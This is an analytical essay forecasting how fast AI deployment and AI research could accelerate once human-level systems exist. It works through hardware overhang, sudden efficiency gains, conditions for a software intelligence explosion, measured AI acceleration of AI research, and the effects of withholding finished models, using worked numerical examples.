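Several of the growth rates Davidson assumed now look too low. He assumed that global spending on computing would double about every three years once investors recognised AI's potential, and that computing per dollar would at first double about as often. Together these imply that capacity grows about 1.6-fold a year, whereas Epoch AI recently measured 2.6-fold growth in AI computing capacity. He also assumed that algorithm quality doubled only every 2.5 years before investors caught on, and noted that faster progress would speed up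 takeoff. Gundlach and colleagues found a 3.2-fold annual gain, which also suggests faster progress, although it is for running models, not training them. Davidson's simulations put the median date for full automation at 2043, or 2034 if human-level AI is easier to train.

The model assumes that capabilities improve smoothly with more computing and research, so it can't be used to predict whether takeoff will be continuous. Davidson separately estimates about a 6% chance of a jump around the human level worth more than ten years of earlier progress. The model does show that takeoff can be fast without such a jump.

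The model's smooth takeoff also narrowly fails Christiano's test, so it would count as fast. In the median results, the doubling time of world output is 8.4 years five years before full automation, 2.4 years two years before, and 0.7 years one year before. A rough interpolation suggests that output would grow by about 85% in the four years before its first one-year doubling, just short of the doubling the test requires. The medians come from different simulations, and Davidson warns that these growth rates are probably too high because the model leaves out delays in deploying AI.

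### How fast is too fast?

A calculation shows how steep a smooth curve can be before it fails Christiano's test. Suppose people do one unit of work a year, AI does *a* units, and AI's contribution grows *r*-fold annually. Total work is 1 + *a* now and 1 + *ra* a year later. The first one-year doubling begins when 1 + *ra* = 2(1 + *a*), which gives *a* = 1/(*r* − 2). The table assumes that output is proportional to total work and leaves out ordinary economic growth.

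| Annual growth in AI's work | AI's work compared with people's when the one-year doubling begins | Growth in output over the previous four years | Time since AI did 1% as much work as people |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.5-fold | 200% | 185% | 5.8 years |
| 3-fold | 100% | 98% | 4.2 years |
| 5-fold | 33% | 33% | 2.2 years |
| 10-fold | 12.5% | 12% | 1.1 years |

If growth is below a threshold of just under threefold, output doubles over four years before it first doubles within one, as Christiano predicts. Above that threshold, the one-year doubling comes first. AI's contribution follows a smooth curve in every row.

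Christiano expected AI's output in a field to take about a year to double once it matched people's, and progress to keep accelerating after that. In 2026, some growth was already faster. Leading developers' revenues were growing about fivefold a year. In the worked example, the number of instances grows 7.8-fold in the year after parity, even if human-level AI's share of the hardware never changes. At that rate, total output would rise by only about 17% in the four years before the year in which it doubled.

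The real economy would probably respond more slowly than the table suggests, because turning ideas into goods also takes machines, buildings and materials. Davidson guesses that unlimited human-level AI without additional equipment would raise world output only about sixfold. He also expects AI's effects to lag behind its abilities in most fields, at least until AI is clearly superhuman.

Even smooth growth in AI deployment could be too fast for institutions. A parliament that sits for four or five years could begin its term with AI doing a hundredth as much work as people and, if AI's work grew tenfold a year, see it do more than people about two years later. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, and that it is worth giving up some time beforehand to get more during takeoff. A period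 of high running costs would provide more time during takeoff.

How much time a costly first version provides depends on how few instances can run at first. The 50,000 instances in the worked example would do about 0.2% as many hours of work as the 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. If the number of instances grew tenfold each year, that figure would reach 12.5% after about 21 months. If the system cost ten times as much at the start and a tenth as many instances ran, reaching 12.5% at the same growth rate would take about 33 months.

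## When would waiting hardware turn the arrival into a jump?

How suddenly human-level AI arrives may depend on whether the software or the computing power to run it is ready last. If computing power is last, the first systems use most of the hardware a project can afford, and their number grows only as hardware gets cheaper. If software is last, hardware has had years to become cheap, so many copies can run as soon as the software works.

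### The order of the ingredients

A simple example is brain emulation, a proposed technology for scanning a person's brain and running a detailed copy of it as software. It requires a good enough scanner, an understanding of how to turn the scan into a working model, and a fast enough computer.

If fast enough computers were the last ingredient to arrive, researchers would emulate small animals first. A mouse has roughly a thousandth as many synapses, or connections between nerve cells, as a person. If the price of computing fell tenfold every five years, a project could afford to emulate a mouse about 15 years before it could afford to emulate a person, and everyone would see human emulation coming. But if the last ingredient were a way to read a synapse's strength from a scan, emulating mice and emulating people might become possible at almost the same time, because computers would already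 be fast enough for both.

Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, applied similar reasoning to AI. A singularity here means a period of extremely fast change that begins when AI can improve itself. They examined a common forecast that processing power beyond that of the human brain would become inexpensive within several decades. The forecast also held that the software for human-level AI would follow within two decades, so human-level AI would probably exist before 2060.

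Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, finds the hardware part of this forecast plausible but doubts that software would follow so easily. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science 20-fold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. He suspects that AI depends on rare insights and on experiments that researchers have to run one after another. In that case, 10,000 people working for one year probably could not beat 1,000 people working for ten.

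If hardware is the limit, Sandberg expects the first human-level AI to run on something like the largest supercomputer of its day. That would leave little computing power for more copies, so growth would have to wait for new hardware. If software is the limit, hardware would keep improving after it became good enough for a human-level AI, and by the time the software was ready there would be far more computing power than one system needs. Sandberg calls this a hardware overhang. Developers could use the spare computing power to run more copies, or larger or faster ones. Salamon (2011) argues that if software is the bottleneck, the hardware may be able to run the first AIs at far more than human speed.

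Suppose a project can first afford the computing for one human-level instance in year 0, and the amount of computing it can afford then grows 2.6-fold a year, the recent growth rate of the world's AI computing capacity.

| Year | Instances if software is ready in year 0 | Instances if software is ready in year 5 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 46 | 0 |
| 5 | 119 | 119 |
| 6 | 309 | 309 |

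If the software arrives five years late, the number of instances goes from 1 to 119 in a day instead of over five years, so nobody can observe the gradual rise. The total is no higher than it would have been without the delay.

Sandberg concludes that an early singularity would be softer and a late one sharper, and that it is hard to argue coherently for one that is both late and smooth. His later paper *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (2014) suggests how a late, smooth one could happen. It simulates many possible dates for the first emulation, which has to wait until the computing, budget, scanner and neuroscience are all ready. Late arrivals were more likely to have faced computational challenges. If a mind takes far more computing to run than people expect, computing could be the last requirement to be met even in a late arrival, and the number of instances would then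 grow gradually.

### Which case fits a costly first AI?

An AI that costs more to run than a person seems at first to fit the computing-limited case, because its software works and the cost of computing limits the number of instances.

*Emulations Go Foom* (Hanson, 2008) describes a similar beginning for brain emulations. Hanson, an economist, argues that an emulation would have little direct value if it cost more than any human wage, after adjusting for its speed. The exclusive right to make one that cost less than most wages would be worth many trillions of dollars, so the first successful project would try hard to cut its costs. It would start selling emulations once their cost fell well below the wages of some profession. Getting regulatory approval and reorganising workplaces might then take months or years.

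In the same online debate, James Miller's *Billion Dollar Bots* explains why the first emulation might be so expensive. Good hardware can make up for poor software, and a project can gather a lot of hardware for a short time. With $300 million, a group could rent about $3 billion worth of computers for 1,000 off-peak hours, which might be enough to prove its emulation worked. The emulation might still take ten seconds to do one second of human thinking. Because of Moore's law, the long-running improvement in computer chips, Miller expects people to be able to foresee cheap emulations years before they dominate the economy.

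That warning would be long only if cheaper hardware were the sole source of savings. At the 30% annual fall in hardware costs that Gundlach and colleagues assume, a system that costs 1,000 times as much as a person would then take about 19 years to reach parity. Adding their 3.2-fold annual gain from better algorithms shortens this to four and a half years. A costly first AI would therefore be limited by computing at first, but software progress would largely determine when it became cheap.

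Sandberg's hardware-limited case is also an imperfect comparison because he assumes that the first AI needs most of a project's computing just to run. A cluster that can train one of today's models can run many copies of it, so his case fits only if each copy takes a great deal of computing, as it would with heavy inference scaling.

Miller's trade-off between hardware and software also means that a system can move from one case to the other. Suppose each instance needs 40 chips, and then somebody finds a way to run it on four. Those 40 chips had been enough for ten instances all along. A large efficiency discovery would therefore recreate the software-limited case after human-level AI had arrived, and the waiting hardware would be the chips that companies had bought during the costly period.

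### One tenfold discovery

Suppose the world has 10 million AI chips, each costing $10 an hour to use. A human-level system needs 40 chips per instance, so each instance costs $400 an hour, while a person costs $100. Some work is valuable enough to justify $400 an hour, and it uses 1% of the chips, which run 2,500 instances.

A discovery then cuts the requirement to four chips per instance and the price to $40 an hour. The same 100,000 chips can now run 25,000 instances. Because the system is now cheaper than people, its developers also move chips from other work, raising its share of the hardware from 1% to 10% over three months.

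The table compares this with a tenfold gain that arrives evenly over a year. In the gradual case, the price takes about seven months to fall to $100, and developers wait until then to start the same three-month increase in the share. Neither case includes new chips.

| Time | Instances after a sudden gain | Instances with a gradual gain |
|---|---:|---:|
| Before the gain | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| First day | 25,000 | 2,500 |
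| 3 months | 250,000 | 4,400 |
| 6 months | 250,000 | 7,900 |
| 9 months | 250,000 | 55,000 |
| 12 months | 250,000 | 250,000 |

With the sudden gain, the number of instances grows 100-fold in three months. With the gradual gain, it grows about 18-fold in its fastest three months, mostly because developers reassign chips. Smooth progress in efficiency would give seven months' notice of parity but would not prevent a surge afterwards. If the share stayed at 1%, the gradual case would never grow more than 1.8-fold in three months, while the sudden case would still grow tenfold in a day.

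The jump would be larger if the discovery came later, because the discovery could use more hardware. If hardware first grew 2.6-fold a year for two years, there would be 68 million chips instead of 10 million, and the same discovery would lead to 1.7 million instances. Sandberg's point about late arrivals therefore also applies to efficiency discoveries. The costly period might even speed up hardware purchases, since Hanson expects news of a successful emulation to attract enormous investment even if the emulation is very expensive.

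Carl Shulman's reply to Hanson, *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, takes this further by pointing out that once an emulation costs less than the engineers who design emulations, a project can expand its research staff by adding hardware. A government could give the project a large part of the country's server farms, letting it immediately run many millions of copies at human speed. In the example's terms, the government would raise the share by decree, without waiting for customers or for contracts to end.

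Shulman calculates how much research a project's emulated researchers do each year by multiplying its available hardware by the number of them that each unit of hardware can run. The same improvement in efficiency therefore adds more research when a project has more hardware. If a project has 3,000 human researchers and hardware for 100 emulated ones, doubling the efficiency adds 100 researchers, or about 3% to the workforce. If it has hardware for a million emulated researchers, doubling the efficiency adds another million.

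Hanson called this a basic economic confusion. Profits from cheap emulations can pay for research, but so can anyone else's money, so being first to make emulations need not help a company make them cheaper. Shulman replied that the leader's money would buy more research than anyone else's, because the leader could rent hardware and run emulations of skilled researchers on it while its rivals still had to hire people. His reply is convincing as long as only the leader can run emulations for less than a researcher's wage. How long that would last depends on how quickly others could copy the method.

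### Would the whole fleet change at once?

A shortage of idle chips would hold back only part of the jump. In the example, the first tenfold increase happens on chips that already run the system, so it needs no extra hardware. The second would be slower if other chips were busy, because developers would have to displace other work. If they could not displace any, the number of instances would stop at 25,000.

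The discovery also has to reduce the use of whichever resource is in short supply. If memory is already the limit, as it may be for long projects, a method that needs a tenth of the arithmetic but just as much memory would allow few extra instances.

Operators could apply some discoveries sooner than others. They can install better serving software on existing machines without changing the model, but a new model design might first need months of training. Outsiders might not see that work, so to them the price would still drop on the day the developer released the new model.

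### How large are single gains?

The example assumes a tenfold gain from one discovery, which would be unusual. Hanson expects engineers to find efficiency gains of several orders of magnitude easily at first, and further gains to be much harder. He thinks a few key insights would bring large gains, but most of the improvement would come from many small changes. Roodman found that prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score. This fits Hanson's forecast of easy early gains, but it does not show how many separate improvements caused the fall.

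Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could make emulations so much more efficient without understanding the underlying software well enough to write a new AI from scratch. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably copy the brain in more detail than necessary, leaving plenty to cut. Similarly, if an AI first reached human level by trying thousands of approaches to each task, its developer might save a lot of computing just by learning which attempts to skip.

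Large total gains can also come from steady progress. Between 1988 and 2003, better algorithms made one benchmark problem in production planning about 43,000 times faster to solve, or roughly one doubling a year on average. That would have looked like a huge jump to someone who had ignored the field in the meantime, but a company that installed each improvement as it appeared would have seen gradual progress.

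Recent language models give a rough idea of how large a single step can be. The price fell 4.5-fold from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.1 Sol, but efficiency may have improved by less, since OpenAI could also have changed its profit margin. WEKA and Nebius increased output 3.7-fold by using a shared store for context. This is a purer efficiency gain, but a machine that initially wasted less work would have gained less.

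Both steps are well short of tenfold, but a smaller gain could be enough, because in the example any gain above fourfold brings the system below the human price. A single tenfold gain would also equal only about two years of algorithmic progress at 3.2-fold a year, making it a two-year discontinuity by Grace's measure. A ten-year discontinuity would be a gain of more than 100,000-fold. The rarity of very large discontinuities in other technologies is therefore only weak evidence against a tenfold jump in AI efficiency.

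### How rivals change the jump

Competition would make a sudden jump less concentrated in one project. Hanson doubts that the leading emulation project could be much more than a year ahead, because information leaks and there are probably few different ways to build an emulation. Shulman replied that organisations commonly keep technical secrets for at least a few months. A lead of a few months would matter in the example, because developers need only three months to move the extra chips.

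Suppose four developers each have a quarter of the 100,000 chips that run the human-level system, and only one of them makes the discovery. Its instances increase from 625 to 6,250, which raises the total from 2,500 to 8,125. If the others copy the method six months later, the total on those chips reaches 25,000. The tenfold increase then happens in two steps of just over threefold, six months apart.

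During those six months, the discoverer would have little reason to charge $40. It could charge just under $100, still less than a person costs, and bring in almost $25 an hour for each chip. Other users pay $10, so it could outbid many of them for their chips. Its rivals could not do the same until they had the method.

Once they did, competition would push the price down towards $40. The system would then also be cheaper than workers who earn between $40 and $100 an hour, so the end of the discoverer's lead could start a second wave of deployment.

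## Could the first costly systems make their successors cheap?

The costly system could itself make the discovery that ends a costly period. A developer could set it to work on AI research, especially on reducing the computing that each instance needs. Every gain would let the same chips run more instances, which could then look for the next gain.

### Paying more than a researcher's wage

An AI researcher that costs more than a human one can still be worth running if it works faster or does better work. Suppose a developer spends $50 billion a year on inference. A discovery that cuts inference costs by 10% saves $5 billion a year, enough to buy 2.5 million hours (about 1,250 years of full-time work) from an AI that costs $2,000 an hour. Even a slow and expensive AI team could therefore pay for itself by making such a discovery.

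Some researchers already use AI that costs more per day than a human colleague would. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median member of its research organisation in mid-August used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay. Those at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000, compared with $800 for a day of human work at $100 an hour. OpenAI's own cost is probably well below its list prices, but the comparison suggests a laboratory will not stop using an AI researcher just because it costs more than a human one.

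Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares two human researchers with a group of AI agents working on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. A score of 0% matched the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% matched a strong model trained on correct answers. The researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. At $100 an hour, the two researchers' week would have cost about $8,000, so the agents cost more than twice as much and closed about four times as much of the performance gap. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

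Efficiency research suits AI because a computer can check whether a program runs faster. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

Gains on code that engineers have already optimised are likely to be much smaller. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) cite AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind agent whose discoveries cut a language model's training time by 1%.

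### The efficiency loop

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the loop with a toy model in which a fixed amount of hardware runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two AI researchers.

The pace after that depends on how much harder the second doubling is. If it takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the third takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps doubling. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish in a month and a half, and each later doubling takes less time than the one before.

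The table applies this model to an AI that initially costs 16 times as much as a human researcher. The AI's efficiency must double four times for its cost to match the human's.

| Papers needed for each doubling | Time to parity | Time for the next 16-fold gain |
|---|---:|---:|
| 3 times as many as for the last | 16 months | 82 months |
| 2 times as many | 8 months | 8 months |
| 1.5 times as many | 5.5 months | 1.7 months |

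The length of the costly period varies only threefold between these cases, while the time needed for the next 16-fold gain varies almost 50-fold. In the fastest case, the same chips could run 16 times as many instances less than two months after parity. In the slowest, that would take nearly seven years.

Eth and Davidson summarise the strength of the loop as the returns to research, which is the number of times AI software doubles in quality when the total research ever done on it doubles. Progress speeds up by itself if the returns are above 1 and slows down if they are below 1. The returns are about 0.6 in the top row, 1 in the middle row and 1.7 in the bottom row.

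### Two conditions for an explosion

Cheap AI researchers are of limited use if they can do only part of the job. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, by Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI, therefore separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is AI's research output per unit of inference compute on the tasks it can do. If an AI does a task better with the same compute, Tadepalli counts this as a gain in efficiency.

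Earlier models treat research effort as a single quantity, which implies that enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible and instead assumes that research consists of many tasks that all have to get done, so too little work on some of them limits overall progress.

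In Tadepalli's model, the number of human researchers and the amount of hardware stay fixed, and the level of AI technology, A, grows at the rate

g = δR^λ / A^β.

R is research output and δ is a constant. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. λ measures how well research scales when more researchers work in parallel, and is below one if they duplicate each other's work. A software intelligence explosion happens if g keeps rising as A rises.

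Progress in A feeds back into research in two ways. A 1% rise in A raises efficiency by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. The last number, σ, lies between zero and one and measures how far extra work on one task can make up for too little on another. An explosion requires both of these conditions:

- **Efficiency:** λη > β
- **Capability:** λμ > (1 − σ)β

In words, AI labour must get cheaper fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas, and the tasks that only people can do must also disappear fast enough. Dividing the left-hand side of each inequality by its right-hand side gives the efficiency returns and the capability returns, and both must be above one. In the long run, the lower of the two determines whether progress accelerates.

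Making AI more efficient cannot make up for the tasks it can't do, because people would still have to do them. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, research output cannot exceed what people would produce alone times 1/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ)). With Tadepalli's central value of 0.61 for σ, an AI that can do half the tasks could raise output at most about sixfold, even if it cost nothing to run.

Capability cannot make up for low efficiency because the chips can supply only a limited amount of AI labour. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips for ten AI researchers. Even if the AI can do every task, the laboratory has the equivalent of at most 1,010 researchers, a gain of 1%. Similarly, a costly first human-level AI could do nearly all the work, but the laboratory could run too few instances to make much difference. The efficiency condition therefore matters most while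 running costs are high.

### How close recent progress comes

Tadepalli estimates each return by comparing the growth of AI's abilities with the growth of research effort. Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, and staff at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the first rate is 1.07 times the second, so the efficiency returns are 1.07. This means each doubling of total research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. Progress would slow if the gain were less than twofold.

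The capability estimate uses METR's time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI completes in half of its attempts, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of its growth to better software. Combining this with data on how long people take to do METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The resulting capability returns are 3.45, although the pattern for long tasks is based on only 15 tasks that take people more than four hours.

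Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, drawing each input from a range that reflects the published evidence.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above one |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Lower of the two | 1.07 | 0.44–2.21 | 49% |

An explosion therefore occurs in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns against treating this as a probability, because the data are too noisy and describe past AI development. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust. Efficiency has the lower returns in 80% of simulations and is the only condition that fails in 37%.

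The rate of efficiency progress is also the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of that uncertainty, compared with 24% for knowing the other five inputs together. An explosion occurs in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The central value of 1.07 depends on how Tadepalli averages four very different estimates. Tadepalli gives half the weight to the 3.2-fold annual gain that Gundlach and colleagues inferred from inference prices, and the rest to three studies of training. The Gundlach estimate alone would give returns of about 1.4. One of the training studies found that improvements that work equally well at any scale of computing produced a total gain of only 2.6-fold between 2012 and 2023, which would give returns of about 0.1.

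Eth and Davidson start from AI that has already automated all AI research, so they need no separate capability condition. From evidence on image recognition, language models and other software, they estimate returns of about 1 to 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a case where hardware stops growing, because past researchers had ever more computing power for experiments. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) extends this work by modelling the initial speed-up from full automation and the distance to the limits of software. Tadepalli lists Davidson and Houlden's central estimate as 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

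These ranges all include one, but they are not independent, because the studies share much of their data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also points out that existing estimates measured training efficiency, whereas inference efficiency determines how many AI researchers a laboratory can run. Nobody knows whether the returns are similar for both. The paper adds that some improvements, such as the transformer design behind modern language models, bring large gains only at large scale, so past progress may overstate what researchers could achieve on fixed hardware.

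### Experiments and training runs

Tadepalli's model covers the computing that runs AI researchers but not the computing used to train new models and run experiments. A shortage of the latter could hold back progress however many researchers a laboratory has. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to an explosion.

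Whitfill and Wu tested whether AI researchers could make up for scarce computing, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so if computing and researchers can easily replace each other, the laboratories should have bought far more computing per employee. The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly they responded. If the elasticity is above one, plentiful AI researchers could compensate for the shortage. If it is below one, they would soon run out of useful work, and an explosion would require ideas to become easier to find as AI advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

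The estimated elasticity was 2.58 when all research computing was counted, so an explosion looked possible. A second estimate used the number of experiments each laboratory could run at close to the size of its leading models. These experiments became more expensive as models grew, and the estimated elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

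Their data are too weak to show which of these results is right. They had 27 yearly observations and no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, the ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments, which is a serious problem because the estimate is meant to measure how laboratories adjust that number. The higher estimate also depends heavily on how the price of computing is calculated, and fell from 2.58 to 0.89 under another method.

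Counting the computing used for experiments as research effort could be enough to reverse Tadepalli's central result. The paper's alternative measure of effort, which includes this computing, grows about 3.2-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold. Dividing the same efficiency progress by this faster growth gives returns of 0.8.

Eth and Davidson answer that AI researchers could get more out of each experiment by catching mistakes before it starts and stopping it once the result is clear. They could also run smaller experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. More efficient algorithms also reduce the computing power each experiment needs.

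This answer is more convincing for research that only aims to make an existing human-level AI cheaper to run, because developers do not need a larger model and can test better serving software on the machines they already have. But AI researchers and experiments would compete for the same chips. If each instance needs 40 chips, a laboratory with 100,000 chips would use 40% of them to run 1,000 AI researchers. This competition would be worst while the system was expensive to run, and would ease as each instance needed fewer chips.

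Training time could also slow the loop, since a new leading model can take months to train. Eth and Davidson expect this to delay an explosion rather than prevent it, because developers can use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. With a 30-fold gain, for example, they could train a model using ten times as much effective computing in a third of the time.

### How much AI speeds up AI research now

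The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports their estimate that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The researchers tentatively attribute about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance and are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

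The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning.

AI speeds up individual researchers more than it speeds up overall progress. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 of its research staff, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff, who know how often people overestimate these gains, gave the lowest figures for value. A controlled trial would be better evidence, but METR (2026) found its latest one unreliable, partly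 because many developers declined to take part if they might have to work without AI.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that research labour must speed up about fivefold to double overall progress. Anthropic had estimated that it would take roughly ten times the gain it was then observing, which Redwood Research calculates to be about a 40-fold speed-up. METR later found that progress had already roughly doubled, which fits the fivefold figure much better.

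People still do the parts of research that are hardest to automate. At OpenAI, agents now do 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday, but very little of their output is high-level planning. Over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a November 2026 test of six leading models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on the organization's own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee.

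Forecasters disagree about what a doubled pace implies. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR saw no strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further.

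But a doubled pace is not enough to tell whether the returns are above one. A large addition of AI labour could double the pace once, and progress could then slow as ideas became harder to find. Anthropic's computing was also growing, so its experience does not test what software could achieve on fixed hardware. METR measured how quickly models became more capable, not how quickly they became cheaper to run. If efficiency had also started to improve twice as fast, the 3.2-fold annual gain from better algorithms would have become about tenfold.

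### A surge or a spread-out rise

Efficiency returns above one make a surge more likely. The chips that ran the costly system could run ever more instances, with each increase coming sooner than the last, and the price would fall fastest after dropping below human wages. A more gradual rise is likelier if returns are below one, because each further price cut would take longer than the last, giving employers and governments more time to adjust.

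Even with low returns, the costly period could be short. In one of Eth and Davidson's examples, full automation of AI research has already shortened the first doubling of efficiency to a month. With returns of 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so an AI that started at 32 times the human cost would match it in about ten months. The next 32-fold gain would take more than three and a half years. With returns of 3, the AI would match the human cost in about ten weeks, and the next 32-fold gain would take about a week if software were still far from its physical limits.

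Both examples assume that AI already does all the research. While the system is very expensive, the loop would be weak because, as Shulman's calculation about emulations shows, doubling efficiency adds little when there are few instances to double. In the laboratory with 1,000 human researchers and ten AI ones, the first doubling would increase the research workforce by 1% and the eighth by 56%. So the loop would do little to shorten the early part of a costly period but could make the price fall much faster towards the end.

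Even after parity, a developer might keep the extra instances for its own research as long as each was worth more there than a customer would pay for it. Public use would then surge only when the developer decided to sell.

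## Does holding a system back make its later release more abrupt?

Human-level AI could be scarce because it is expensive, but also because of deliberate restrictions. A government might pause development or limit the size of training runs, or a company might keep a finished model for its own staff. When the scarcity comes from high costs, each fall in price brings in some new buyers, and anyone can track the price. But a decision to withhold a system can be reversed in a day, and outsiders may not know how far its running cost has fallen by then.

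### How long a hold has to last

In the worked example, the system costs $2,000 an hour when it is first ready, and a professional costs $100. The table shows what a hold would do if the system's cost fell 13-fold a year and the world's capacity to run it grew 7.8-fold a year.

| Length of hold | Price per hour on release | Instances if all AI hardware ran the system |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | $2,000 | 91,000 |
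| 6 months | $555 | 250,000 |
| 1 year | $154 | 710,000 |
| 2 years | $12 | 5.5 million |

If the developer holds the system back for six months or a year, it still costs more than the professional when it is released. The public has had less warning, but the price still has to fall before most employers will buy. After a two-year hold, the system costs far less than the professional, and it undercuts both workers on $100 an hour and workers on $25 on the day of release. If the developer had sold it from the start, it would have undercut the first group after 14 months and the second about six months later.

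Costs might fall more slowly than this during a hold, because part of the 13-fold fall comes from competition between sellers. If costs fell 4.6-fold a year, the rate Gundlach and colleagues found for open-weight models, they would be about $95 an hour after a two-year hold, just below parity.

### Whether developers can catch up

Most writing about holding AI systems back concerns limits on training. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, Stein-Perlman argues that such a limit leads to rapid progress later only if it ends suddenly or developers find a way around it, and if they can then catch up to where they would have been without it.

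Stein-Perlman describes two simple models of catching up. In one, capabilities follow an underlying curve, and a laboratory returns to it as soon as a pause ends. In the other, a two-year pause leaves the laboratory two years behind permanently. Stein-Perlman thinks the truth lies somewhere between them and suggests asking how much weaker GPT-4 would have been if somebody had trained a model of that size in 2018. If it would have been much weaker, developers needed more than hardware, and a stock of better chips would not let them catch up at once.

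Developers also learn from experience, so a training run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the developer had completed one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. Progress in AI brings in revenue, investment, staff and data too, and a paused developer misses out on some of each. Stein-Perlman therefore considers it far too strong to say that slowing AI is bad for safety because it creates an overhang.

How a limit ends depends partly on its design. It might expire on a fixed date, a court might strike it down, or a government might repeal it after a rival country pulled ahead. Stein-Perlman advises governments to plan from the start for how a limit will end, for example by raising it gradually or replacing it with safety audits of large training runs.

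A finished model that a company withholds meets the second condition almost automatically, because it is already trained and the company's engineers can reduce its running cost in the meantime. Stein-Perlman points out that if developers stop only deployment, they can also keep learning from training, so the model they eventually release may be more capable as well as cheaper to run.

Limiting training but not chip production could also increase the number of copies that can run at release. A commenter on the AI Impacts post expects such a limit to widen the gap between the computing power available and the small amount each copy needs. Stein-Perlman replied that the absolute cost of inference matters more than this gap.

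### Precedents in other technologies

Jeffrey Heninger looked for historical cases of overhang in AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023). He starts from a hypothetical in which governments ban progress in AI capabilities worldwide for five years, then lift the ban completely. Chips improve during the ban, so developers can train much larger systems as soon as it ends.

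He looked for other cases in which steady growth paused for an outside reason, then quickly returned to its old trend because inputs had improved. His main sources were the 135 entries in the Performance Curve Database, most of which track a technology's average cost and output, and 21 AI Impacts case studies of technological progress. Together, these contained several hundred graphs.

The closest case Heninger found was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 as the Second World War drew industry into other work. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose extremely quickly for two years, but they didn't quite reach the old trend before progress paused again. Heninger notes that little money went into these cars, and that in a more important technology somebody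 might have fitted a jet engine sooner.

Optical cables fit the expected curve better, but the delay came from the technology itself, because one new generation of cable needed three technical changes at once. Heninger also considered the US prohibition of alcohol from 1920 to 1933, during which industrial methods improved. He found no comparable cost data, but Americans drank less just after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in cost.

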